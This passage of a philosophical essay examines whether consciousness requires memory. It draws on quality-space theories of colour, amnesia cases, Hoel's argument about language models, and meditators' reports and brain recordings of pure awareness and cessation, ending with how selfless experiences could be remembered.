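Suppose that 100 neurons respond to colour and that scarlet excites numbers 10 to 19, crimson 14 to 23 and blue 70 to 79. This coding is sparse because each colour excites only a few neurons, which serve as its address. It is also smooth because similar colours excite overlapping groups. Scarlet and crimson share six neurons, while scarlet and blue share none. A mechanism that had learned this layout could compute how similar two colours are from their addresses alone. The mantis shrimp seems to code colours differently, with a separate detector for each, so its code would place red no closer to purple than to green.

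In Lau's theory, activity in sensory areas produces an experience only if a mechanism at least partly in the prefrontal cortex classifies it as a sign of something really there, rather than as imagination or random noise. Lau thinks the same mechanism knows the layout of the map. As evidence, he and his colleagues note that frontal areas can direct attention to red things, which requires some record of which sensory neurons respond to red. They count this record as procedural memory, the kind involved in riding a bicycle, because people use it without being able to put it into words.

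One experiment hints at where the map might be. When people imagined moving from one mixture of two smells to another, part of their prefrontal cortex showed the hexagonal pattern that some neurons use to track an animal's position in a room. But Fleming and Shea (2024), in *Quality space computations for consciousness*, caution that when people have explicitly learned such a map, the pattern may reflect the demands of navigating it rather than what the smells are like.

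### Fear of a snake

Emotions involve explicit memory as well, according to LeDoux. The review *Transcutaneous Auricular Vagus Nerve Stimulation to Improve Emotional State* summarises his 2021 account with the example of someone who comes across a snake. Stored knowledge lets the person recognise the snake and know it may be dangerous. Episodic memory then adds the self, so the person fears what the snake might do to *them*. LeDoux holds that every emotion includes this self-awareness, which Tulving called autonoetic.

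LeDoux (2025), in *What the functions of consciousness are*, supports this by separating the feeling of fear from the body's response to danger. He cites evidence that the brain circuits that make a rat freeze differ from those that construct a feeling of fear. So a rat that freezes may feel afraid, but its freezing doesn't show that it does.

H.M. is a difficult case for the claim about emotion. After visiting his mother in hospital, he felt uneasy even though he had forgotten the visits, so he did not need an episodic memory of what had upset him. LeDoux could answer that H.M. still knew who he was, remembered his childhood and connected the feeling with his parents. But then the emotion would depend on a lasting sense of self, which is much less than a working episodic memory.

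### Memory or wiring?

LeDoux calls procedural memory a "grab-bag notion" covering every kind of memory that people do not consciously experience, including habits, conditioned blinks and what sensory areas learn. The map of colours counts as procedural memory if the brain learned it, as it probably did in part. Fleming and Shea describe an experiment in which training strengthened the brain's connections between two points in the visual field. Afterwards, the distance between untrained points also looked different.

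But genes also shape the map. The eye's light receptors respond to overlapping ranges of wavelengths, which makes some colours harder to tell apart even before any learning. If two people had identical maps, one learned and the other grown without learning, the same neurons would respond to scarlet in both, and the same mechanism would classify the activity as real. Lau's theory gives no reason to think that scarlet would look different to them. On this theory, the experience depends on the map's layout, and learning is only one way for a brain to get that layout.

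If an innate layout counts as memory, the claim that experience requires memory is close to saying that experience requires an organised brain, which few people would deny. If only a learned layout counts, the claim is more interesting but probably false as a constitutive requirement, because the second person seems to be a counterexample. Lau and his colleagues say only that the layout probably depends on learning, which is a claim about how people come to have it.

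*Representationalism can connect neuroscience and philosophy* instead defines phenomenal consciousness as the conscious experience of what someone retrieves from long-term memory. Experience would then require memory, but only by definition.

### The first experience

If the quality of an experience comes from comparing it with earlier ones, a person's first experience would have no quality, and it is hard to see how something without quality could be an experience. If it were not one, there would be nothing to compare the second with either, and so on, so no one could ever start having experiences.

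Lau and his colleagues sometimes raise this problem themselves by describing perception as remembering how something compares with past experiences. But their theory can avoid it, because the map records which stimuli a brain can tell apart, not which ones the person has seen. A newborn whose colour neurons already overlapped in the right way could see red as red the first time. The brain could also learn some of the map's layout from unconscious signals before the first experience.

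Lau thinks a creature that could only ever experience a single flash of light would not see the flash as having any particular colour. Fleming and Shea call this the whole-structure view, on which how one colour looks depends on the creature's entire map of colours, including those it is not seeing. They compare the experience of a colour to the blue dot on a phone's map, which shows where someone is in relation to everywhere else on the screen. The alternative is that people experience only relations between things they are actually experiencing, such as a red cup and the green table under it. On that view, a single colour is more like the level of mercury in a thermometer, which belongs to a range but doesn't show the rest of it.

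Rosenthal also defines qualities by their relations, but he denies that each quality depends on the whole map. He thinks it depends only on its closest neighbours, the ones a person can barely tell from it. If he is right, removing blue from someone's map would not change scarlet.

Fleming and Shea suggest an experiment that could decide between these views. Researchers would change the structure of the map, then artificially recreate the exact activity that scarlet used to cause. If scarlet then looked different, the rest of the map would be part of the experience. Showing the person scarlet again would not be enough, because changing the map might also change the activity that scarlet causes. The techniques are easiest to use on animals, but it is difficult to find out how a colour looks to an animal.

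Such a result would also be a problem for Lau. In his theory, the frontal mechanism's own record of the relations between colours gives the experience its quality. For the whole map to matter, the frontal areas would have to reproduce all of it. Fleming and Shea think this is harder to accept than theories on which the map stays in sensory areas, although Fleming helped Lau develop the quality-space proposal.

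### Whether relations are enough

Philosophers have long imagined two people whose colour experiences are swapped. When Anna looks at a tomato, she has the experience Ben has when he looks at grass, and the other way round, with every other colour swapped to match. They can tell the same patches apart, and both call tomatoes red. If such a swap were possible, Anna and Ben could have the same map but different experiences.

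Rosenthal answers that whether a swap could go undetected depends on the shape of the map. If the map is lopsided, any swap would change some of the distances, and a test could detect it. If the map is symmetrical, a swap would leave every distance the same, but he argues that the two halves would represent the same qualities and so collapse into one. The first part of this answer is good, but the second isn't convincing. Two colours could have matching relations to all the others and still be easy to tell apart, so it would be odd to count them as one.

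*Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2023) tested how well colours can be identified from their similarity relations alone. It compared how people with typical colour vision, people with red-green colour deficiency, and GPT-4, a language model, judged the similarity of 93 colours. A computer tried to match each group's colours to another's using only the pattern of similarities. The patterns of GPT-4 and of people with typical vision corresponded. For people with colour deficiency, the computer correctly matched only 7.5% of the colours with those of people with typical vision. It matched 1.1% with GPT-4's, which is one colour in 93, as expected from guessing.

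The pattern of relations among colours can be specific enough to pick out individual ones, and people who see colours differently have detectably different patterns. This supports Lau's use of the map. But GPT-4 produced a pattern like that of people with typical vision, and few would conclude from its judgements that it sees red. The pattern alone can't show whether there is any experience. Lau would agree, because he thinks experience also needs the mechanism that classifies sensory signals as real.

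A further difficulty is that people can tell apart colours that look the same to them. Rosenthal describes experiments in which people judged two slightly different colours to be identical, yet responded to the difference when matching them. The map, which is based on just noticeable differences, therefore gives the two colours separate places. Rosenthal can accept this because he thinks mental qualities have unconscious aspects. For Lau, it means that a map built from discrimination is more detailed than the experience it is supposed to describe.

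### Why amnesia doesn't refute the theory

H.M.'s kind of amnesia mainly affects explicit memory, which depends on the inner parts of the temporal lobes. Knowledge of the layout of colours would be an implicit memory stored elsewhere, and H.M. had learned it long before his operation.

To refute the theory, we would need to find someone who had lost the layout but still saw colours normally. Someone who had lost it would presumably be unable to tell colours apart, and almost any theory of vision predicts that this would change how colours look. Studying patients is therefore unlikely to show whether the layout matters because it is a *memory* or because it is part of visual processing.

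### Must a conscious system keep learning?

In *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, Hoel (2025) argues that stored knowledge is not enough for consciousness, because a conscious system must also go on learning. Scientists test a theory of consciousness by comparing its predictions with what a system does and reports. Any system that never changes could in principle be replaced by a table listing the right output for every input. If a theory counts the system as conscious and the table as unconscious, it makes different predictions for identical behaviour, which Hoel thinks refutes it. If the theory classifies both the same way, it depends only on behaviour, so no behaviour could contradict it. A fixed table can't replace a system that learns, because that system may later answer the same question differently. Hoel concludes that language models, which stay fixed once they are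 in use, are not conscious, and suggests that in humans "every experience must leave a trace".

Hoel's definition of learning is broad enough to cover people who form no new lasting memories. A system counts as fixed only if earlier inputs could never change its response to the same input. H.M.'s short-term memory still worked, so his answer to a question could depend on what he had just heard. Hoel also counts changes in the brain that do not immediately show in behaviour. So neither amnesia nor midazolam is a counterexample. The requirement is much weaker than it first appears, because the trace may last only seconds.

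The argument also assumes, as Hoel admits, that a testable theory of consciousness exists and that theories no behaviour could contradict are false. Without this assumption, the argument shows only that nobody could test whether a system that never learns is conscious, so learning would be required for evidence of consciousness but not necessarily for consciousness itself. Someone who thinks there is a fact about the red spot in colour phi, even if no one can discover it, can also think there is a fact about whether a mind that retains nothing is conscious.

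## What meditators report about awareness without content or time

A mind that retained nothing could not tell us what its experience was like, so the nearest evidence comes from people with ordinary memories. Some experienced meditators describe periods of being wide awake with no thoughts, no perceptions and no sense of time. If they are right, Hobbes was wrong to think that always sensing the same thing is almost the same as sensing nothing. Their reports also suggest an argument that consciousness needs no memory, since someone who is aware only of being aware does not seem to be remembering anything.

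### What practitioners do

In concentration practice, which Buddhists call samatha, a person keeps their attention on one thing, such as the breath. When their attention wanders, they notice, remember what they meant to do and return to the breath. With training, some people enter deep absorptions in which they barely notice their surroundings. In insight practice, or vipassana, people watch whatever sensations and thoughts arise, moment by moment, without judging them. Practitioners in the Tibetan traditions of Dzogchen and Mahamudra try to recognise awareness itself, whatever else is present.

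People who practise Transcendental Meditation silently repeat a mantra. Its founder, Maharishi Mahesh Yogi, promised a state "beyond all thinking and beyond all feeling" (quoted in Bachmann, 2014, *Accounting for Pure Consciousness*). The review *Mindfulness, cognition, and long-term meditators* sorts practices by whether people focus, release, imagine or move, rather than by tradition.

All these practices use memory at the start. Someone who returns to the breath has to remember that they meant to follow it, and someone repeating a mantra has to remember the mantra. The relevant reports describe what happens later, when the effort stops.

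### Four states with similar descriptions

In quiet awareness, inner chatter has mostly died down, but faint experiences remain, such as the feel of breathing, a passing thought or mild contentment. Gamma and Metzinger (2021) report in *The Minimal Phenomenal Experience questionnaire (MPE-92M)* that some meditators describe this contentment as an "invisible smile".

In pure awareness, even the faint content seems to disappear. The philosopher Metzinger (2020), in *Minimal phenomenal experience*, quotes Walter Terence Stace, an earlier writer on mysticism, who noted that mystics report a "complete emptiness, vacuum, void" in which they are still conscious, although one would expect them to fall asleep. One meditator called it "as pure as white fresh fallen snow". Another, whom Saketh, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026) quote in *Non-duality in brain and experience of advanced meditators*, said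 "There was an experience, but it had no address", and remembered no self at its centre.

Some meditators also lose the sense that time is passing while still seeing the room around them. One report in Metzinger (2024), *The Elephant and the Blind*, reads: "As if the pause between thoughts grows very long, but without waiting." Waiting involves expecting something, so this person may have stopped looking ahead. But they also called the pause "very long", which suggests that they had some sense of its length, at least when they described it.

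Cessation is different because practitioners do not claim to have been conscious during it. They describe a complete gap, followed by unusual clarity and calm. Brief cessations last a few seconds and tend to come unprompted in deep insight practice. In extended cessation, which Buddhists call nirodha samāpatti, a few highly trained people enter the gap deliberately and stay for minutes, hours or longer. *Neurophenomenological Investigation of Mindfulness Meditation "Cessation" Experiences Using EEG Network Analysis* (van Lutterveld, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) reports that experts often describe a brief cessation as "a momentary awareness of the extinction of experience". Taken literally, this phrase describes an experience, which may occur at the edge of the gap, as experience fades or returns.

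If practitioners are right that they have no experiences during cessation, then cessation cannot be an example of consciousness without memory. It could be one only if they were wrong, and had experiences that they did not remember.

### Minimal phenomenal experience

Metzinger wanted to find the simplest form of conscious experience and study it first, as physicists study an idealised gas before a real one. He proposed that pure awareness in meditation might be this form and called it minimal phenomenal experience, a term he took from the philosopher Jennifer Windt. His working hypothesis was that it lacks any sense of self, any representation of time and any location in space.

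From Eastern and Western texts, Metzinger drew six features that descriptions of the state tend to share:

- wakefulness
- low complexity, meaning little or no content
- "self-luminosity", a brightness that need not be visual
- availability to introspection
- a sense of knowing, without knowing anything in particular
- the degree to which it seems like direct contact with reality, as opposed to a state of mind

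On his account, a state belongs to the category if it has enough of these features, and some states are better examples than others, as a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. So a state called a minimal phenomenal experience may still have had some content.

Metzinger also proposed that the brain keeps a predictive model of its own tonic alertness, the general readiness to respond that a person sustains for minutes or hours whether or not anything happens. He suggested that pure awareness is how this model's content is experienced when little else is present. If so, the state is about being awake, even though it seems to be about nothing.

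### The questionnaire

Gamma and Metzinger used an online survey to study how meditators describe the state. It ran from January to April 2020 in five languages. Metzinger emailed committed meditators and asked them to pass on the link, and the researchers then invited meditation groups around the world through social media. Of the 2,466 people who answered the opening question, 2,257 said they had experienced pure awareness at least once, 131 said they had not, and 78 did not understand the idea.

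Those who said yes picked one experience, preferably one they remembered especially clearly, and answered 92 questions about it by moving a slider between 0 and 100 for each. Some questions were simple, such as whether they had had thoughts or spontaneous memories, and how alert they had been. Of the 3,627 responses, 1,403 were complete enough to use. Half of these respondents were over 52, more than three-quarters meditated regularly, and a typical respondent had been meditating for ten years.

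The researchers then sorted the questions into 12 groups that people tended to answer alike, which together accounted for 44% of the variation in the answers. Three questions about time (whether people had experienced time, its passage and its duration) fell into one group with questions about effort and desire. Questions about experiencing a "now" and a "here" fell into another, along with alertness. Losing the sense that time is passing therefore seems separate from losing the sense of a present moment.

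Thoughts, mental images, memories and plans formed a separate group. People who reported less time, effort and desire also tended to report fewer thoughts and memories, but the correlation was modest (0.31, where 1 would be a perfect match). Effort and a sense of time may fade together because both are part of pursuing a goal. Meditators may also have learned from their teachers that these things fade together, and answered accordingly.

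The survey collected 1,403 reports of any experience of "awareness of awareness", whether or not other contents were present. Some people described pure awareness alongside sights, sounds or thoughts, so the reports can't all be counted as consciousness without content. Grouping the questions shows which answers go together, but not how many people had no thoughts or no sense of time.

The sample and the questions have other weaknesses:

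- Respondents were volunteers with a strong interest in meditation, and 63% answered in German. The first 1,000 to finish could claim €50. More than 60% of the responses were too incomplete to use, so those who finished a long questionnaire may differ from those who gave up.
- Metzinger took the questions from the contemplative literature and from advanced practitioners, mostly of vipassana and Zen, the two most common practices in the sample. Many respondents would have recognised the vocabulary.
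- Some questions suggested their own answers. One asked whether "an emptiness that has awoken to itself" would be a good description, which few people would have come up with unprompted.
- The researchers asked about a quality of radiance twice in almost the same words, and only about half of the people gave answers within 10 points of each other.

Gamma and Metzinger acknowledge most of these problems. They add that participants, asked for an experience they remembered clearly, may have chosen their most impressive one instead of a typical one, and that some experiences may have happened decades earlier.

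The purest cases, called "full-absorption episodes", are defined as those in which pure awareness is the only quality the person can *later* remember and report. A more basic difficulty is that an episode would meet this definition even if faint thoughts came and went without leaving any memory. As with the red spot in colour phi, having no thoughts and having thoughts but instantly forgetting them would lead to the same report.

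One advantage of the written descriptions is that people chose their own words. The survey collected 1,171, of which 841 were usable, and *The Elephant and the Blind* prints more than 500. Metzinger uses them to support the hypothesis that consciousness can exist without thought, perception, time experience or a first-person perspective. He chose which ones to print, so the book shows what kinds of description people give, but not how common each kind is.

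One writer insisted that pure awareness is not an experience, and recalled realising each time, "This is not an experience now." The report doesn't show whether this realisation came during the state or just afterwards. If it came during the state, the state contained a judgement that mentioned the present. If it came afterwards, the judgement was about something the person had retained.

### Recording pure awareness

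A brain recording could help if it showed that people were awake while the processes behind thought and memory had stopped. Researchers have not yet come close to showing this. In *Decreased electrophysiological activity represents the conscious state of emptiness in meditation*, Hinterberger, Schmidt and colleagues (2014) recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 50 people with varying amounts of meditation practice. The participants tried to remain in "thoughtless emptiness", and at other times focused their attention or stayed open to whatever was happening. The researchers associated emptiness with decreased activity, but the brain can still be very active when activity measured at the scalp decreases.

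Saketh and colleagues measured how quickly brain activity changes by comparing a signal with time-shifted copies of itself and finding the shift at which the similarity fell by half. A longer shift means slower change. In beginners and non-meditators, the shift was longer when they watched their breath than when they responded to pictures on a screen. In advanced meditators from the Isha Yoga tradition, it was about the same for both tasks. The smaller the difference between tasks, the more a person reported that the boundary between themselves and the world had dissolved.

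This finding is about non-dual awareness, in which the division between self and world fades. People can have that experience while hearing traffic or watching the breath, so this is not a recording of awareness without content. The finding also does not suggest that brain activity stops depending on its recent past, since the measure relies on signals that show this dependence in every group.

*Without birth, without death*, a 2025 paper by the psychologist Zoran Josipovic, explains why better recordings will be hard to interpret. Pure awareness often comes with bliss, visual patterns or strong emotion, and the brain activity behind these could be mistaken for the activity behind awareness itself. Years of practice also change the brain.

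### Recording cessation

Researchers have recorded cessation more often, but in very few people. In the earliest study, of six brief cessations in two meditators, fast rhythms across the scalp became more synchronised. Three later studies used the same recordings of one man, Daniel Ingram, a meditation teacher with 26 years' experience and a co-author of the studies. He meditated in 29 sessions and graded the clarity of each cessation himself. The researchers analysed 37 of the clearest.

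Much of their work concerns the alpha rhythm, which cycles about ten times a second and is strong when people relax with their eyes closed. In Chowdhury, van Lutterveld and colleagues (2023), *Investigation of advanced mindfulness meditation "cessation" experiences using EEG spectral analysis*, alpha grew weaker before each cessation. It began to fall about 40 seconds beforehand and was lowest immediately afterwards, according to *Electrophysiological signature of cessations*, a summary by the study's funder, the BIAL Foundation. Van Lutterveld and colleagues then measured how consistently the alpha rhythms at different electrodes stayed synchronized. This synchrony declined over the last 20 seconds or so before a cessation and recovered over the following 40.

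van Lutterveld, Cahaly and colleagues (2026), in *Brain criticality and advanced meditation "cessation" events*, used a measure that sounds as though it bears directly on memory. It gives a number for how far the brain's activity at one moment depends on its activity much earlier:

- At 0.5, the signal is random noise, and the past does not matter.
- Between 0.5 and 1, the signal tends to go on as it has been going, more strongly as the number approaches 1.

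Statisticians call this "long memory". The number jumped between about 11 and 3 seconds before a cessation and stayed high for more than 20 seconds afterwards. In an additional analysis, it dipped briefly around the cessation. The term describes how a measurement depends on its earlier values, as a river's level depends on its level last week, so these changes don't mean that Ingram was remembering more or less.

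A more serious gap in the evidence is that the main analyses include little of the cessations themselves. Each cessation came with an involuntary blink that swamped the signal, so these analyses left out about three seconds on either side. Because cessations usually last only a few seconds, the remaining data mostly cover the approach to the event and the recovery from it.

Extended cessation lasts long enough to avoid this problem. Ruben Laukkonen and colleagues published preliminary recordings of it in 2023. According to the BIAL Foundation's *Voluntarily turning off consciousness*, these showed less alpha synchronisation than in waking or napping, as is also seen under ketamine and propofol. But people can have vivid experiences while unresponsive on ketamine, so we can't tell from this pattern whether a meditator was experiencing anything.

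Matthew Sacchet's group at Harvard has since made more detailed recordings, combining electrical and magnetic measurements (Shinozuka and Sacchet, 2025, *Neural complexity and extended cessations*). In five meditators, alpha waves weakened and brain activity tended to become more complex, whereas it usually becomes simpler in sleep and anaesthesia.

Yang, Kadambi and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous suspension of phenomenal consciousness during extended cessation*, scanned three men aged 32, 46 and 66, who estimated that they had meditated for 9,000 to 35,000 or more hours. Each man tried to enter cessation three times in a row for about 15 minutes and pressed a button when he began and when he came out. For comparison, the men silently recounted the events of the past week and counted down from 10,000 in fives.

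The researchers measured how closely the activity in each tiny patch of brain rose and fell with that of its neighbours. During cessation, this local synchrony was higher in visual areas and lower in the hippocampus, much of which H.M. had lost, and in several areas involved in emotion and judgement. Some regions showed the opposite pattern in one man, who had developed a different way of entering the state.

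Yang and colleagues interpret the results as showing that experience stopped while brain activity continued. But they define extended cessation as the absence of *reportable* experience, which they established by asking the men afterwards. Lower synchrony in the hippocampus fits their interpretation, but it would fit just as well if the men had experiences and failed to store them. The extra synchrony in visual areas makes the second possibility a little harder to dismiss. They admit that this extra synchrony is counterintuitive, but reply that synchrony within an area does not show that anyone is seeing anything.

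*When even awareness stops* (2024), an introduction to an interview with Laukkonen, takes this objection further. It argues that cessation reports establish only that "a subject doesn't remember having been conscious", and that the meditators must have been conscious in some way, because otherwise they would not have known when to come back. Its publisher, Essentia Foundation, promotes the view that reality is fundamentally mental.

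The first point is correct, and applies equally to dreamless sleep and anaesthesia. The second is weak, since many people wake shortly before an alarm without watching the clock all night. But it points to something the recordings don't explain. The men in the scanner decided to return after about 15 minutes before they entered the state. If that intention determined when they came out, their brains must have retained it and kept some track of time while they were, by their own account, conscious of nothing. Yang and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how this works.

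### Which kinds of memory seem to be idle

| Reported state | Memory that seems to be idle | Memory that may still be working |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet awareness | Recollection, planning and most inner speech | Working memory for the aim of the practice, sensory memory, storage for later recall |
| Pure awareness | Inner speech, rehearsal and recollection | Retention over a fraction of a second, whatever sustains alertness, storage for later recall |
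| Awareness without time | Conscious time-keeping | Unconscious timing, retention over a fraction of a second, storage for later recall |
| Cessation | Every kind of conscious remembering | Unconscious timing, a retained intention to return |

Quiet awareness gives the least support to the idea that consciousness can exist without memory. A person who feels the breath going in and out is following something that changes, and a person who knows they are meditating still remembers what they set out to do.

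Reports of pure awareness provide the most evidence on whether consciousness requires memory. People would probably notice themselves rehearsing, since rehearsal is a kind of inner speech, and they would also notice thinking about yesterday. The men whom Yang and colleagues scanned described something similar just after cessation, when they were aware of no particular object and their own life stories were typically absent. Two of them said that thoughts then returned, followed by bodily sensations and inner speech. These reports are reasonable evidence that people can be conscious without recollecting or rehearsing anything.

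They are much weaker evidence about processes that nobody notices even on an ordinary day. Meditators in pure awareness stay awake and alert, often for minutes, so their state at one moment must help to determine their state at the next. Whether that counts as memory depends on the definition, as it did with the kettle that keeps its heat. If Metzinger is right about the predictive model, the case for calling it memory is stronger. Such a model typically works by correcting its last estimate:

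new estimate = old estimate + weight × (new signal − old estimate)

A model of alertness that worked like this would have to keep the old estimate until the new signal arrived. It would therefore retain information about how alert the person had just been, even if nothing in the experience seemed to be about the past.

Reports of timeless awareness need similar care. When a meditator reports having had no sense of time, the experience may still have lasted a while, and the brain may still have been timing events. Someone absorbed in a film has no sense of the minutes passing but still notices if the sound goes out of sync with the actors' lips.

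Meditators describe these states afterwards, so the only kind of memory their reports show to have been working is later recall. People detect even a cessation only by remembering what came before it and noticing a discontinuity. In the one session where Ingram marked his cessations by pressing a button, he typically did so 3.6 seconds after the blink began. It is unclear how anyone can recall a state without thought, self or time, but the state must have left some trace unless people reconstruct it entirely from their expectations.

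### From "nothing was being remembered" to "no memory was at work"

The argument from meditation to consciousness without memory can run like this:

1. In pure awareness, a person is conscious but has no thoughts, recollections or sense of time.
2. Someone with no thoughts, recollections or sense of time is not remembering anything.
3. If someone is not remembering anything, no memory process is at work in them.
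4. So a person can be conscious while no memory process is at work.
5. So consciousness does not require memory.

Premise 1 relies on the reports, and a sceptic can say that the content was merely faint, hard to describe or quickly forgotten. Even if every report is accurate, premise 3 does not follow from premise 2. In premise 2, "remembering" means something a person is aware of doing, such as thinking of yesterday. For premise 3 to follow, it would have to mean any process that carries information from one moment to the next, and people are unaware of most of those. A person reading this sentence uses their memory of what the words mean without remembering learning any of them. When red and green discs fuse into yellow, the experience depends on a trace of the red that nobody is aware of.

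The argument holds only if its conclusion is weakened. If "memory" covers only what people would notice themselves doing, the reports support the claim that consciousness does not require recollection, rehearsal or inner speech. This agrees with the evidence from amnesia and adds to it, because H.M. and Clive Wearing still talked and held things in mind for seconds, whereas meditators in pure awareness seem to do neither.

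The reports also pose a problem for theories that tie consciousness to the contents of working memory. Allen and colleagues' view implies that a person with an empty awareness buffer should be aware of nothing. Bachmann makes a similar objection to representationalism, the view that every experience represents something. He argues that pure consciousness has no content and that representationalism therefore cannot account for it. Defenders of either theory can reply that the state has a very simple content, such as alertness or silence. Metzinger himself asks whether people might report some experiences as empty even though they have content. No one has found a way to distinguish such experiences from truly empty ones using reports alone.

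Husserl's retention is a special case because it is supposed to be part of experience, not a hidden process behind it, so meditators might be expected to notice if it stopped. But retention would be very hard to notice in a state that never changes. If the moment just gone was exactly like this one, being aware of both would feel much like being aware of one. We should therefore expect reports of timelessness whether retention has stopped or there is no change to notice. This makes McKenna's point that people never seem to go "timeless" doubtful as it stands, but the reports do not show that experience can do without retention.

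### Josipovic on awareness and memory

Josipovic (2025), in *Without birth, without death*, argues that awareness is independent of memory because the two are different things even while both are present. His argument therefore does not need a moment at which memory switches off. He counts memory, attention, imagination and decision-making as *functions* of consciousness, processes that create and alter what a person experiences. He identifies consciousness itself with non-dual awareness, which reflects whatever is in front of it, including any memories, as a mirror does, without creating or altering it.

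He argues, first, that the contents of experience keep changing while the awareness of them remains much the same. Second, awareness comes before the functions in the sense that it is simpler. It requires a minimum of alertness, but people can be aware without selecting anything to attend to, labelling it or judging it. Third, awareness knows itself directly, without forming a thought or image of itself. If so, people don't need to look back at an earlier moment to find out that they were aware, as James thought they must do with their feelings.

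Locke used the comparison with a mirror to ridicule the idea of a soul that never remembers its thoughts, while Josipovic uses it to describe what awareness is like at its simplest. Locke's ridicule does not refute Josipovic, because Locke objected that such thinking would be useless, and something useless can still exist.

Josipovic's account gives good reason to distinguish awareness from the act of remembering, but awareness could still depend on memory, as a flame depends on a candle's wax. To show that awareness is independent of every kind of memory, he would also have to show that it could continue without the memory traces that last a fraction of a second, and he cannot establish that from what awareness is like.

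He anticipates such resistance, writing that people cannot reach non-dual awareness by logical analysis and that critics who look for contradictions in descriptions of it often attack a straw man. He relies instead on current research, contemplatives' reports and more than forty years of his own practice. This is a fair defence of the descriptions, but it gives little support to a claim that awareness can occur without certain brain processes, since someone could describe awareness perfectly and be wrong about what produces it.

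Metzinger holds that pure awareness is a representation the brain builds of its own alertness, while Josipovic holds that it involves no mental representation at all. On Metzinger's view, awareness probably depends on whatever short-lived memory that representation needs. On Josipovic's, it might need no memory, although he requires alertness, which still has to last. More reports of emptiness and timelessness will not settle the disagreement, because both views can explain why the state seems empty and timeless. Josipovic also claims that awareness stays much the same from one experience to another, but the evidence for this depends on memory, because a meditator can judge that today's awareness is like yesterday's only by remembering yesterday's.

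## How an experience without thought, self or time can be remembered

Meditators can describe pure awareness only because they remember it, but it is hard to see what they could be remembering. A memory of a walk might include the trees, a sore heel and being there. A meditator who had no thoughts, saw nothing and had no sense of being anyone seems to have had nothing to store.

We can state the difficulty as an argument:

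1. A person can describe a past experience accurately from memory only if they remember having had it.
2. To remember having had it, they must remember something it contained, or remember being aware of themselves as the one having it.
3. Pure awareness contains nothing, and people in it are not aware of themselves.
4. So nobody can describe pure awareness accurately from memory.

Even if this argument is sound, pure awareness could still occur, because the conclusion is only about the evidence for it. But nearly all of that evidence consists of those descriptions.

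### The missing self

Metzinger raised the problem about the self in his 2003 book *Being No One*, long before he surveyed meditators. People who describe a state without a self draw on memories of their own lives, and he asked how the state could have become part of those lives. He called such a report a performative self-contradiction, which means denying "something that is presupposed by what you are currently doing". Saying "I am not speaking" out loud is a similar mistake.

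Millière and Newen (2022), in *Selfless Memories*, reply that the reports only look contradictory. If Mary says "When I was meditating, I did not exist", she means that she had the experience without a sense of herself, since she can hardly mean that Mary was meditating and Mary did not exist. This sense is easy to overlook in daily life. For example, people reaching for a car key implicitly feel that they are making the movement and that the arm is theirs (Ruhr-Universität Bochum, *How is it possible to remember selfless experiences?*).

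That leaves the question of how Mary can remember the experience as hers. Millière and Newen think that remembering an event involves three steps:

1. A reminder revives a trace that holds the gist of the event.
2. The brain fills out the gist with general knowledge to make a full scene.
3. The person describes the scene.

They think that at the second step the brain usually adds the information that the person was involved in the event and that the memory comes from their own experience. If so, the original experience need not have included any sense of self. Similarly, someone who finds a picture of an empty beach on their camera can know that they took it, although they are not in it.

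Their evidence that the brain adds these facts separately comes from a man called R.B., who had a head injury. He could recall scenes from his earlier life in detail and knew that he had been there, but they felt as if they had happened to someone else. Many people have a milder version of this experience with early childhood, when they can picture themselves taking their first steps but know that they got the scene from their parents.

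The brain also needs some way to tell that an experience without a sense of self belongs to the person's past. Millière and Newen suggest two. People who have imagined a scene can usually remember imagining it, so a scene without any such memory probably comes from experience. People also remember what happened before and after the experience. One person who had taken psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms, described losing their "ego" one part at a time, then a void, then objects and thoughts returning until "there was a 'me' again". The void fell between two periods that were clearly part of this person's own past.

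R.B.'s case is weaker evidence than this account needs. He presumably had a sense of self during the events he later remembered without one, whereas Mary would have to remember as hers an experience that had no sense of self. His case makes hers more believable because it suggests that the feeling of owning a memory arises at recall. But according to The Brains Blog's *The experience of ownership in memory* (2019), R.B. is the only relatively clear case of the disorder.

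Researchers also disagree about what R.B. had lost. Fernandez (2023), in *The ownership of memories*, proposes that a memory feels like one's own when it seems to match the past, not because one feels identical with whoever witnessed the scene. If he is right, Mary's memory is less puzzling, because a memory could seem to match the past even if it included no sense of anyone witnessing the scene.

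### Whether it is a real memory

Lin (2021), in *Memory and retrospective reports of totally selfless states of consciousness*, is more cautious and asks what a person could have stored during a selfless experience and what they could have in mind when they later recall it.

| Stored at the time | In mind at recall | Lin's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| A sense of self | A sense of self | Ruled out, because a selfless experience has no sense of self to store |
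| A sense of self | No sense of self | Ruled out for the same reason |
| No sense of self | A sense of self | Possible, but not a genuine memory, because recall has added something |
| No sense of self | No sense of self | Possible and genuine, but a rare and strange kind of remembering |

The third assessment depends on the philosopher Sven Bernecker's strict rule that a genuine memory may lose parts of the original experience but may not gain any. The rule could also exclude ordinary memories in which people see themselves from the outside, as when they remember watching fireworks. Mary's brain adds the information that the experience was hers, which is true, so her description could be accurate even if philosophers refuse to call the result a memory.

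In the fourth case, Mary would have to recall a state without any self while being her usual self. Lin thinks this would be R.B.'s condition in reverse, since Mary would feel that the memory was hers without finding herself in it. Lin doubts that knowing "this is my memory" is enough for her to say "this happened to me".

Lin also points out that a memory with no self in it doesn't show that the experience had none, because people remember only part of what they experience. Mary may have had a faint sense of being there and failed to retain it. This is easy to imagine on Millière and Newen's account, in which the stored trace is only a sparse gist. Their account can therefore explain both how people remember a selfless experience and how an ordinary experience could come to seem selfless in memory.

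The philosopher Sascha Fink, whom Lin discusses, suggests that people who report losing themselves may be describing something else. Their sense of self may have grown to include everything they were aware of. They may have lost one of several feelings of self and kept the rest, or realised that they had never had such a feeling. In each case the report would be sincere and would describe something real, but not a period without any sense of self that interrupted ordinary experience.

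Millière and Newen's defence requires memory to work during the selfless experience. Mary can recall the gist of her experience only if her brain stored it while it was happening. They show how people could accurately report a state without a sense of self, but not how they could report a state without memory.

### The missing content

A gist has to be the gist of something, but reports of the purest experiences seem to describe nothing that a gist could contain. Metzinger quotes the philosopher Jonathan Shear, who wrote that people remember pure consciousness and know they were not asleep, but do not remember it "as anything at all".

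One answer is that people remember only the moments just before and after the experience. Metzinger thinks that during the purest episodes the brain stops forming the usual autobiographical memories. In his view, only entering and leaving the state can become an accurate part of someone's life story. The meditator would remember their thoughts fading, then a bell, then thoughts starting again, and would conclude that they had been awake with an empty mind in between.

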